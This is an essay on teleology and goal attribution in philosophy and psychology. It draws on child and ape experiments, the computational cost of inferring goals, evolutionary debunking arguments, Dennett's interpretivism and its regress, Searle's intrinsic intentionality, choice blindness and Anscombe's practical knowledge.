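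In experiments published in 1999, Kelemen asked schoolchildren and adults to choose between physical explanations and explanations by purpose for the properties of living things and rocks. For both, the children chose purposes more often than the adults did. She then tried telling children beforehand, in purely physical terms, how such objects form. Only the fourth-graders, about nine or ten years old, changed their preferences at all.

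Adults may still have the tendency and have learned to suppress it. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) tested this in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* by asking physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations true or false, with some of the scientists under time pressure. Some explanations wrongly appealed to a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. The hurried scientists accepted more of these than the unhurried ones, and time pressure had the same effect on undergraduates and other adults of the scientists' age. The hurried scientists remained accurate on control sentences, so they were not just agreeing with everything or reading carelessly.

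The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted explanations by purpose overall than the undergraduates and the other adults. In a second experiment, they did no better than scholars in the humanities. Kelemen and colleagues conclude that long education reduces the tendency to accept such explanations, but that training in science doesn't reduce it further. They think people explain things by purpose by default. Spinoza held a similar view, tracing belief in final causes to a habit of asking what things are for.

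Most of this work was done by and on people in countries with a Christian background, where children may hear that God made the world for a reason. Rottman (2016) argued that if the tendency is universal, it should also appear in China, where religious and philosophical traditions are very different. Schachner and colleagues (2017) tested this with Chinese schoolchildren and adults. The children attributed purposes to natural things that have none, but did so less in each higher school year. The adults, who were not under time pressure, accepted purposes only where science allows them. The tendency is therefore not confined to Christian cultures, though these results don't show that it is equally strong everywhere or that children would have it regardless of what adults told them.

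It is also unclear how hurried adults understand the sentence about trees when they accept it. Animals do breathe the oxygen that trees produce, and with three seconds to decide, an adult may take "so that" to mean "with the result that". The control sentences show that adults can still tell true from false in general, but they don't rule out this loose reading. A loose reading is a less likely explanation when a child says that mountains came to exist to hold the earth down, because mountains have no such effect.

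Even on the strictest reading, giving a rock a purpose differs from giving a triangle a goal. A child who says that rocks are pointy to stop animals sitting on them gives the points a function, but she need not think the rock is trying to do anything, and no movement prompted her answer. People watching the aliens dropped a goal within a step or two once the route stopped fitting it, whereas most of Kelemen's younger children still gave rocks a purpose after hearing how rocks form. The maze experiments are evidence that people can track goals accurately, and the experiments on rocks and rivers are evidence that they also attribute purposes to things that have no goals.

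## Whether goal-based explanation was selected for

Many psychologists think natural selection gave people their readiness to explain things by goals. That would account for the infants who expect a ball to take the shortest path, and perhaps for the children who think rocks are pointy for a reason. Set out as an argument, the idea is:

1. Animals that could predict what other animals would do were more likely to survive and reproduce.
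2. Describing another animal by its goals predicts what it will do at less cost in memory and time than describing its mechanism.
3. Animals differed in how readily they used such descriptions, and their offspring inherited the differences.
4. So the readiness to describe others by their goals spread.

Dennett supports the second premise with his view that genetic and cultural evolution have mostly settled how much accuracy we give up for simplicity. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects has to track them one at a time, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. The anteater's description is cruder, but the anteater would gain little from a more accurate one.

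This shows that evolution can favour crude descriptions, but not that it favoured describing animals by their goals. The alternative to describing a leopard by its goals was a list of habits, such as "a crouching leopard will spring", since no animal could describe a leopard by its neurons. Suppose a baboon needs to know which fig tree a rival will go to. There are eight trees, any of which may be in fruit, and the rival may start from any of 12 places. That makes 12 × 2⁸ = 3,072 situations, and a baboon that relied on a list would need an entry for each. "It goes to the nearest ripe figs" covers them all, provided the baboon knows where the trees are, which it has to know anyway to feed itself. With only one tree, a habit would do just as well.

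### What other animals can do

Much of the evidence that predicting behavior from goals is useful comes from apes competing for food. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, describes experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one entered a room from opposite sides to find two pieces of food. A barrier hid one piece from the dominant, who would take any food she could see. The low-ranking chimpanzees went for the hidden piece much more often, even when they had to choose before the dominant came in. When the barrier was transparent, they had no preference. They seem to have expected the dominant to go for food she had seen, and this got them food they would otherwise have lost. An ape that eats more probably has more offspring, but the experiments did not measure that.

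Testing whether an animal understands a goal is harder. If a man tries to open a box and succeeds, his goal and the result are the same, so an animal may be reacting to either. *Unwilling or unable?* explains that researchers therefore use actions that fail. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004), Call, Hare and colleagues had a human feed a chimpanzee through a clear panel but withhold the food on some trials. Sometimes he was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it himself or teased the ape with it. At other times he was unable, and dropped the food on the way or tried to push it through a hole that was too small. The researchers closely matched each unwilling action with two unable ones in how the food moved and where he looked.

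The chimpanzees got no food either way, but they showed more impatience and left sooner when the man was unwilling to give it than when he was unable to. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues found in *Unwilling versus unable* that human infants also react more impatiently to an unwilling adult at nine months, but not at six. Eating the food and teasing an ape with it have little in common as movements, but they are linked by the man's not wanting the ape to have the food, so this is the kind of case in which Bennett thought ascribing wants was legitimate.

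Tomasello describes a later experiment that makes it less likely that the chimpanzees had simply learned a separate cue for each action during years of taking food from people. A man got up from a stool and turned towards a bucket where the chimpanzees had earlier received food. They usually rushed to the bucket ahead of him, but if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, they stayed where they were for longer, although the man's movements were identical. In another study, apes looked at the object a human usually reached for before the human reached, even after the object had changed places, but they made no such predictions about a mechanical claw. In 1997 Tomasello and Josep Call had concluded that there was no solid evidence that nonhuman primates understood others' intentions, but experiments like these changed Tomasello's mind.

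The results for monkeys are less clear. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, tested 15 Tonkean macaques. The unwilling experimenter kept moving a raisin up to a feeding hole and back. The unable one made the same movements but hit a shutter that closed the hole. The distracted one left the raisin on the table and moved a pebble instead.

| What the macaques did | Unwilling | Unable | Distracted |
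|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent trying to grab the raisin or pebble | 34.8% | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| Begging gestures per trial | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Time spent yawning and scratching | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.0% |

A monkey might behave like this because it can tell when someone means to feed it, or only because it understands how shutters work. It has reason to grab at a raisin in an open hole whatever the human wants, and grabbing leaves less time to beg. Canteloup and Meunier doubt that frustration explains the results, because macaques yawn and scratch when frustrated, and these macaques did so more with the unable experimenter than with the unwilling one. That difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure, though it was significant in their statistical model. Canteloup and Meunier accept that a rule about barriers could explain what they saw. They also cite an earlier study in which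 capuchin monkeys distinguished unwilling from unable humans but did not respond this way to inanimate rods. This is better evidence that monkeys recognize intentions, since a rule about barriers should apply to rods too.

If chimpanzees and people both inherited this ability from a common ancestor, it is at least six million years old, and if macaques have it too, it may be more than 25 million years old. But African grey parrots have also behaved as if they understood the difference, and *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar ability in dogs. The last common ancestor of parrots and people lived more than 300 million years ago and probably had no concept of goals, so either the ability evolved more than once or some of these animals learned it from living with humans who fed them.

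This uncertainty makes the premise about inheritance the hardest to test. Nobody can measure how extinct apes varied, but researchers have compared twins on related abilities. In 2005 Claire Hughes and colleagues reported on more than 1,100 pairs of five-year-old twins, who had answered questions about what other people think and feel. The children's environment accounted for most of the differences between them. This does not rule out selection, which may have removed most of the inherited variation in how readily people see goals. Similarly, people have two hands because of their genes, but most differences in the number of hands come from accidents. If selection did remove that variation, studying twins today can reveal little about how the tendency to see goals spread.

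### The cost of finding a goal

A goal description saves effort only after the observer has found the goal. "It wants the figs" is short, but to reach it the observer has to rule out other things the animal might want, and animals often want several things at once. If an animal may or may not have each of 20 goals, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of goals.

Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, proved that in the inverse planning model, finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate the difficulty with two methods. The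 first takes *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, and the second takes 2ⁿ:

| Size of the problem | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | about 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

A faster brain would not help much, because each item added to the problem doubles the time needed to solve it. Settling for a rough answer would not help much either. *Intentional communication* points out that for many NP-hard problems, even finding an answer close to the best one is intractable.

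These results apply to goal inference in general, but some cases are much easier. Blokpoel and colleagues looked for restrictions that make the problem tractable, so that the time needed no longer explodes as the rest of the problem grows. Inference is tractable if the observer has only a few questions to answer about the other's goals, and each question has only a few possible answers. For example, if an antelope needs to know where a leopard is heading and what it is hunting, and there are five possibilities for each, it could check all 25 combinations one by one. Limiting both the number of actions the observer sees and the number that were available is not enough to make inference tractable.

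Inference is also tractable if each question has few possible answers and one combination of answers is much more probable than the others. An observer who finds a combination with a probability above one half can stop searching, because no other can be more probable. A hunting leopard probably meets both conditions, but a colleague's unexpected compliment may meet neither. Goal descriptions may therefore have taken the least computation in the cases that mattered most for survival. This supports the selection argument, but it doesn't explain cases like the compliment.

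People seem to manage harder cases by considering only a few goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed what word the person was spelling. The model that best matched their guesses used the letters to come up with some possible words, then checked whether the person's actions fit those words. It was about as accurate as a model that weighed hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. It also explained the mistakes people made when the letters were misleading. If a stack reads "ower", for example, you may think of "tower" and "power" and overlook "flower".

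### When false alarms pay

Selection can favour a habit that leads to many mistakes, provided the mistakes are cheap. Suppose an animal hears 100 rustles in the grass, and a leopard makes two of them. Staying put when there is a leopard costs 1,000 units of whatever selection counts, and running from nothing costs 10. If *p* is the probability of a leopard, the animal should run whenever

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 10

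which is true if *p* is above about 1%.

In practice an animal has to decide how much evidence to wait for. If it runs only on good evidence, let us say it detects 60% of leopards and runs from 5% of the harmless rustles. If it runs on slight evidence, it detects 95% of leopards but runs from half the harmless rustles. Over 100 rustles, the average costs are:

| When it runs | Leopards missed | Needless runs | Total cost |
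|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 | 2,000 |
| On good evidence | 0.8 | 4.9 | 849 |
| On slight evidence | 0.1 | 49 | 590 |
| Always | 0 | 98 | 980 |

The nervous animal in the third row does best, though fewer than 4% of its alarms are correct. If the penalty for running from nothing were 20 instead of 10, the calmer animal would do better, with a total loss of 898 against 1,080. So selection does not always favour false alarms, and how many it favours depends on the penalties.

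The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed this idea as error management theory. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie had already used a similar argument to explain why people see faces in clouds and attribute storms to gods. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", which leads them to perceive agents on very little evidence.

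The calculation favours only running, and an animal can run without believing that there is a leopard, just as you can insure your house without believing that it will burn down. The calculation also concerns whether a leopard is there, not what it is trying to do. The rule "run from rustles" works without any idea of a goal. Attributing goals becomes useful once the leopard is in view and its prey has to guess which way it will go, and then a wrong guess in either direction may be fatal.

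Direct evidence for a special detector is weak. In 2010 Elisa Mascalzoni, Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that newly hatched chicks prefer an object that appears to start moving by itself over one that something else has pushed. In 2007 Joshua New, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reported that people notice changes to animals in a photograph faster than changes to vehicles or other objects. These results suggest an inborn interest in animals and in things that move by themselves, but they do not show a bias towards detecting agents that aren't there.

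If the bias evolved to protect people from predators, fear should make it stronger. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested this in experiments published in 2019 and found little sign that threatened people detected more agents by mistake. The familiar examples of seeing too many goals don't fit the theory well either. Heider and Simmel's students were not under threat and knew that they were watching a film of triangles, and a child who says that rocks are pointy to stop animals sitting on them has not mistaken a rock for an animal.

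### Rival explanations

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki thinks people attribute goals to shape one another's behaviour more than to predict it. A father who tells his daughter "You want to share your sweets with your brother" may have no evidence that this is true. He is teaching her what she is supposed to want, and if she learns it, she will be easier to understand later. Zeppi and Blokpoel list imitation, teaching, norms and the stories people tell about themselves among the processes that Zawidzki calls mindshaping.

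If goal attributions are mainly predictions, we should drop them when they fail, but if they are mainly a means of shaping people, we should often try to change the person instead. People are likely to reproach a man who lights a cigarette after saying he wanted to give up smoking. Zawidzki's view also suggests that we should understand members of our own society much better than outsiders. But German and Shuar adults could both recognise chasing, fighting and courting from movement alone, so people probably don't need shared customs to recognise simple goals like these.

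Zawidzki also claims that mindshaping makes it feasible to infer goals, by making people more alike. Zeppi and Blokpoel compared this claim with the tractability results. Customs may reduce the number of goals people pursue at once, limit the actions open to them and make those actions less ambiguous. But every known tractability result also requires that each question about a goal have few possible answers, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no mindshaping process that would ensure this. People who share all their goals may still have many. Mindshaping therefore can't yet explain how people infer goals so quickly, although selection could still have favoured mindshaping because it makes cooperation easier.

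The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn to read minds much as they learn to read print. Literate people have brain areas that specialise in written words, yet writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for selection to have produced those areas. In her view, adults pass on the idea of mental states by talking about them, and it is mainly culture that has refined it. If so, children who hear less of this talk should be worse at mind-reading. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language had developed since the 1970s. The first signers, whose language had few words for mental states, did worse on a test about false beliefs than younger signers, and improved after learning more of those words.

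The twin study fits Heyes's view too. Both results, however, concern a richer kind of mind-reading than recognising an animal's goal. Six-month-olds expect efficient movement before they can follow a conversation, and chimpanzees distinguish unwilling from unable people. Heyes attributes many such results to simpler processes of attention and memory. That is plausible for some, but harder to accept where the experimenters controlled for cues those processes could use, as Liu and Spelke did with curved paths. Children may learn from others how to think about beliefs but recognise goals without being taught.

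Other researchers suspect that understanding goals is a by-product of planning one's own actions. The baboon that finds its way to the figs already has a map and a way of choosing a route. To predict a rival, it could work out what it would do in the rival's place. Selection would then have favoured planning, and the ability to predict others would have required little more. Canteloup and Meunier mention cells in the macaque brain that are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform a similar one. Tomasello describes chimpanzees that had looked through a screen lid and seen the food inside a box. When the lid later looked opaque from where they stood, they still expected a human at the original angle to see through it.

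If the by-product account is right, animals should find it hard to understand actions they could not plan themselves. *Action Categorization in Rhesus Monkeys* reports that tamarins, rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees preferred a container that a human had grasped to one on which he had dropped his upturned hand. The researchers who found this suggested that monkeys may not see the upturned hand as purposeful because they never move like that. But a later study of Tonkean macaques and capuchins found no evidence that they distinguished deliberate from accidental actions. Human infants see goals in the movements of boxes and discs, so they don't need a body like that of the thing they are watching.

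Tomasello combines the by-product account with selection. He suggests that apes first monitored their own goals and perceptions and later attributed similar states to others, because competition for food made this useful. Fruit grows in clumps that a dominant animal can monopolise, so others have to find ways to get food despite her. He predicts that species with better self-control will also understand others better, and that competition for food may matter too. If understanding others were only a by-product, competition should make no difference. Orangutans spend much of their time alone, but they were the only apes in one experiment to take account of whether a human had been free to choose a different tool. That single result fits the by-product account slightly better, though the orangutans' ancestors may have been more sociable.

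### What a selective origin would show

If selection favoured a readiness to see goals, a debunker can argue that it favours useful habits of thought whether or not they lead to true beliefs. On this view, we would see goals even if there were none, so seeing them is no evidence that they exist. Someone who thinks the same history supports our beliefs about goals can reply that goal attributions were useful because they made correct predictions, and that they could hardly have kept doing so unless they tracked a real pattern.

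The philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins say the second argument needs a "Milvian bridge", a reason to think the beliefs succeeded because they were true. They named it after the battle that the emperor Constantine won in 312, a victory he credited to the Christian God. He needed a reason to think he would have lost if Christianity had been false. For goals, we can ask whether seeing a goal would have been just as useful if the behaviour had not followed the pattern of one.

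An antelope that expects a leopard in plain view to cut across its path benefits only if leopards do cut across the paths of their prey. The argument that selection vindicates goal-based explanation therefore works here, but it supports only the claim that the leopard's movements have the pattern of a goal. The antelope is equally safe whether the leopard represents its prey or has many separate habits that happen to lead to it. Selection also could not favor the belief that leopards love meat and seek what they love over the belief that they hate meat and seek what they hate, since both lead the antelope to run the same way.

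Bogdan (1994), in *Grounds for Cognition*, makes the bolder claim that organisms were objectively goal-directed long before any of them could recognise a goal, because their genes program them to maintain and reproduce themselves by pursuing goals. On his account, creatures like us later came to understand one another as goal-directed and could use that knowledge to get what we wanted. If he is right, the ability to recognise goals evolved in a world that already contained them. But a debunker doubts that the world contained goals, so this history can't be used to answer him. It is safer to start from the pattern in the leopard's movements, which even a debunker can check.

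A nervous animal that runs from rustles in the grass does well even though more than 96% of its alarms are false, so the success of its policy gives it little reason to believe any one of them. The debunking argument therefore casts doubt on the belief that there is a leopard behind a particular bush, but not on the existence of leopards, because running from rustles would only have wasted energy if there had never been any predators in the grass.

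The debunking argument also applies to the purposes that people see in rocks, rivers and storms. Thinking that a storm is angry doesn't change its course or help anyone predict it. If people hold such beliefs because a habit that works for animals has spread to everything else, the origin of the beliefs gives us no reason to think they are true, but it doesn't show that they are false. To show that rocks aren't pointy in order to keep animals off, we need a geological explanation of their shape.

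Neither argument quite fits the father who tells his daughter that she wants to share her sweets. His statement is useful even if it is false when he makes it, as a debunker would expect. But if she takes it to heart, she will come to want to share, and anyone who then predicts that she will offer her brother a sweet will be right.

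## The goals of the interpreter

Interpreters attribute goals because doing so helps them get something they want. A father who tells his daughter that she wants to share her sweets is trying to get her to share them. An antelope that works out where a leopard is heading wants to stay alive. These goals are a problem for the view that goals exist only in our attributions, because somebody would then have to attribute them to the interpreters.

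### An argument that never ends or goes in a circle

Ann, a zoologist, says that a mouse wants cheese, because this helps her to predict where it will go. The objection to treating the mouse's goal as nothing more than her convenient description has four steps:

1. A system has a goal only if some interpreter finds it convenient to describe the system that way.
2. A description is convenient only for someone who has a goal that it serves.
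3. So the mouse has a goal only if some interpreter, such as Ann, has one.
4. Ann is a system too, so she has a goal only if some interpreter of hers has one, and so on.

Bob may interpret Ann, and Carol may interpret Bob, but the number of interpreters is finite. If nobody interprets Carol, she has no goals. Nothing is convenient for someone without goals, so Bob has no goals either, and neither do Ann and the mouse. If Carol has goals anyway, something can have goals without an interpreter.

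Ann could also interpret Carol, which would close the circle. But that wouldn't explain how any of them came to want anything, because nobody in the circle would want anything until somebody else in it did. Some circles do work, since people accept banknotes largely because other people will accept them, but those people already want things such as bread and shoes.

Robert Williams, quoted in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, complains that Dennett's view leads to "a morass of circularities" if we read it as an account of what beliefs are. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, discusses the related theory that you believe whatever an ideal interpreter would judge you to believe. He points out that this theory takes the interpreter's own beliefs for granted, so it might be true but could not tell us what it is to have a belief.

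### Patterns that nobody has noticed

The simplest reply is that the regress never starts, because goals don't need an actual interpreter. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, even if no one has found it. Mice were presumably going after food long before anyone described them, and their movements already had the pattern of a goal.

Someone who wants to keep the interpreter could say that a system has whatever goals an ideal interpreter *would* attribute to it. Byrne gives several cases against the corresponding claim about belief. One is a believer who gives off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near. Another has excellent evidence that nobody is watching him, and would stop believing this if anybody were. The most ordinary case is a woman on a walk who notices a rabbit in long grass, gives no sign of it and soon forgets it. If she had met a hunter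 a minute later, she might have mentioned the rabbit, so she did believe it was there, but nobody could have discovered this by watching her.

An interpreter could correctly identify what the woman believed by knowing what she would have said to the hunter. But if such facts determine what she believed, we may as well appeal to them directly and leave the interpreter out.

Which pattern to use still depends partly on the observer. Jones bets on bar code because he is in a hurry, and an observer's computing power affects how much a goal shortens a description. Neither fact restarts the regress. A pocket calculator can run out of memory without wanting anything, so a description can be too long for a system that has no goals. Jones's hurry gives him a reason to use bar code, but the pattern would be in the dots anyway. The objection is stronger in Ella's case, where two accounts predict equally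 well and her friends prefer one because of what they care about. Even there, it applies only to the few goals on which the accounts disagree.

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* adds that an interpretation should not depend on the interpreter's private interests. A lion cares about different things from a zoologist, and the right interpretation of the lion depends on what matters to the lion. The only interest the paper allows the interpreter is an interest in truth, which every agent has, since anyone who wants to know whether the lion is hungry wants to know whether it is *true* that the lion is hungry. This prevents the lion's goals from varying with the zoologist's tastes, but an interest in truth is still an interest, so the circle remains. The paper accepts the circle as a feature of how we study minds. We can't interpret anyone without using ideas such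 as truth and reason, though the physical facts may still determine what everyone believes and wants.

### An interpreter made of parts

Another reply is that a mechanism can interpret. The method that Orseau and colleagues tried on the moving triangle calculates the odds that the triangle is an agent by multiplying and adding probabilities. We can explain every step without saying that the computer has a goal.

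Zawidzki uses this idea to defend Dennett against the charge of circularity. He says that the intentional stance is "recursively applicable", meaning that an interpreter's behaviour also has a pattern that another interpreter could find. There could be any number of further interpreters, but the pattern in Ann's behaviour doesn't depend on them, just as a photograph exists whether or not anyone photographs it.

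A critic will say that the computer only produces numbers, and that the numbers are about a triangle because the programmers read them that way. If the same inputs had recorded the movements of a crane in a warehouse, the same calculation would have been about the crane. The computer would then be an interpreter because of how people read its output, and we would still need to explain what makes people interpreters.

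### An American coin machine in Panama

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". Beliefs, fears and goals have it, as well as intentions. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, John Searle holds that words have only derived intentionality, which they get from the more basic, intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because people use it that way. But the shopper's desire for milk is about milk whether or not anyone uses or interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. If Searle is right, the regress of interpreters stops at people.

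Dennett rejected this contrast between people and their artefacts. His example is the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the tester into a certain state, and the customer gets a drink. Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, put it into the same state. Physically, the tester detects quarters and slugs equally well, and we call accepting a slug a mistake only because the makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

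Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. Dennett reports that Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 had the same weight, size and metal as American quarters, so the machine accepts them. In Panama an American quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says the machine detects balboas correctly from the first coin if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it because it would accept them. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing.

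Searle could agree with all of this, because it concerns a machine. Dennett thinks the same is true of people. He imagines that Jones, who knows horses, wakes up on a planet whose animals look just like horses but belong to another species. When Jones sees one, he may be wrongly thinking that it is a horse or rightly thinking that it is one of the local animals. Those who believe in original intentionality think there must be a fact about which thought he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that if both interpretations work equally well, there is no such fact.

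Dennett also asks you to imagine that you want to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and build a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, escape from danger and bargain with other robots, so it must make plans you could not have foreseen. Another robot may even persuade it to adopt that robot's cause instead of yours. Dennett argues that if this robot has only derived goals because you built it for your purposes, then our own goals are derived too, because natural selection built our bodies as survival machines for our genes.

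Dennett argues that the source of purposes need not have any idea of a purpose, so our wants could come from genes even though genes don't want anything. The title of his paper, *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, comes from a nineteenth-century critic who objected that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect machine without knowing how. Dennett agrees that the theory implies this and thinks it is true. Selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, though nobody was there to notice. If selection supplied the first purposes in this way, they needed no interpreter.

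But Dennett can't rely on this answer if he also says, as he sometimes does, that functions depend on interpretation. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. We can say that its eye mistook the pellet for a fly, or that the eye correctly detected a small dark moving thing and a later stage in the brain made the mistake. Dennett holds that no fact about evolution decides between two well-supported readings like these. If *every* function needed an interpreter, natural selection could not have supplied purposes before there were interpreters. The regress can stop if history settles some functions, even if it leaves others partly open. Frogs' ancestors survived by eating flies, not lead, so snapping at the pellet is a mistake, even if history doesn't settle where the mistake occurred. Millikan, who agrees with much of Dennett's account, thinks the uncertainty is usually confined within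 narrow limits like these, which makes her version better suited to stopping the regress.

"Derived" can also mean two things. A goal can be inherited, like a house that now belongs to the heir, or borrowed, like a house the owner can take back. The coin tester's purpose is borrowed, since new owners can change what counts as a mistake without touching the machine. Our goals are more like an inheritance from natural selection. Someone who decides not to have children, for example, has no obligation to follow the purpose her genes were selected for. By the same standard, the robot that deserts you seems to have goals of its own, even though someone made it. Dennett is therefore right that a history of design doesn't separate people from machines, but people are still not in the same position as the coin tester.

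Choi (2025), in *Can Natural Teleology Ground Logic?*, objects that Dennett's account assumes what it should explain when he applies it to logic. On that account, selection favoured good reasoning because true conclusions are useful, which already relies on the idea of truth. Choi concludes that our use of logic presupposes original intentionality. But an explanation of reasoning isn't false just because it has to use reasoning, just as an optician's explanation of how eyes work isn't false because she needs glasses.

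### Whether anyone can deny having aims

Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland avoid the problem more drastically, by denying that there are any beliefs or desires. If nobody has goals, nobody needs to explain where an interpreter gets them. In 1987 Lynne Rudder Baker argued that this position undermines itself. When Churchland asserts that there are no beliefs, he presumably believes what he says and aims to convince his readers. If he has no beliefs or aims, it is hard to see how he differs from a parrot that makes the same sounds. It is also unclear how we could have a reason to accept his view, since accepting a view seems to mean believing it.

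Churchland had already answered this kind of argument in 1981, with a parody. Someone who believed that living things contain a vital spirit might have told a sceptic that his denial refuted itself, because a man without vital spirit would be dead and could not deny anything. This argument assumes that life requires a vital spirit, which is what the sceptic disputes. In the same way, Churchland thought, anyone who accuses him of refuting himself assumes that assertion requires beliefs. He expected neuroscience to explain assertion in some other way. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* similarly argues that we should take seriously the flat denial that we have thoughts about things, even though many philosophers regard it as beyond doubt that we do.

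The parody shows that Baker can't win just by defining assertion in terms of belief. But the sceptic about vital spirit could point to his breathing and digestion to show that he was alive, whereas an eliminativist still has to say what separates an assertion from a noise, or a lie from a slip of the tongue, without mentioning what the speaker thinks or is trying to do. No one has given such an account in any detail. Until someone does, Baker has a good case against accepting eliminativism. It is not a proof that eliminativism is false, because a claim can be true even if asserting it would make it false, as "nobody is saying anything" was for most of the Earth's history.

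Her charge applies to anyone who says that all goals are fictions, because a fiction needs an author who has the goal of writing it. Someone who counts goals as real patterns avoids the charge, since he can say that his own assertions belong to such a pattern.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

An experiment published in 2005 by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea that the regress stops because each of us knows our own goals directly, without interpreting ourselves. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times for each person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

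People noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting the cases in which they later said they had suspected something. In the other cases, people explained choices they had not made, and some gave reasons that could not have been their original ones. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wore none. The experimenters found explanations of real and swapped choices about equally detailed, emotional and confident. This effect is now called choice blindness.

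Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux had found a more extreme case in the 1970s, in a patient they called P.S. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The experimenters showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled most of his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that produced this answer had not seen the snow. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation, and Gazzaniga later named the system that produces them "the interpreter".

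The experiments show that people can explain their own choices by working out a plausible reason, without noticing that they are doing so. Self-attribution is therefore at least partly interpretation. However, P.S. was one patient with an unusual brain, and his speech system lacked information that it would normally have had. Participants in the face experiment were choosing between strangers and had little at stake. They would probably have noticed a swap in an important choice between people they knew. They also had good reason to think they had chosen the face in their hand, since the experimenter had just told them so.

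This doesn't support the view that goals exist only in attributions. We can say that P.S. was wrong about why he chose the shovel only because something else, the snowy scene, had led him to choose it. If giving his explanation had been enough to make it true, he wouldn't have been confabulating.

### The shopper and the detective

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A man at a pump, for example, can say that he is filling the tank without watching his arms to find out. Anscombe called this practical knowledge.

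Anscombe compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and he should correct it. If the man's own list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not fix it. Interpreters are like the detective, but a person's knowledge of what he means to do is more like the list.

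Choice blindness doesn't refute this. Johansson and Hall's participants were inferring reasons for a choice they had already made, and they knew that they had been choosing between faces. But practical knowledge has limits. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He may not know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it is, he is making it intentionally. He probably knows without looking what he is trying to do, but not whether he is succeeding.

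When a woman tells her friends she is going to run a marathon in April, she gives them a reason to rely on her and herself a reason to train. If she stays in bed, they will say she gave up, not that she predicted wrongly. So stating a goal can commit a person to it, which helps make the statement true. Even a mistaken statement can have some of this effect. In a later study by Johansson and Hall's group, people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice became more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again.

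In *The intentional stance and cultural learning*, Michael describes a similar process in children. Taking the intentional stance towards adults helps children learn from them and so become more like them. Other people can then understand the children better by taking the same stance. On this account, the stance works partly because people who use it become easier to interpret.

An attribution can help cause a goal without constituting it. A false rumour that a bank has run out of money can make customers withdraw everything, but the bank is then really empty, whatever anyone says. Commitment also can't be the source of all goals. The woman who announces her marathon already wants her friends to believe her, and a baby who cries for milk has not committed herself to anything.
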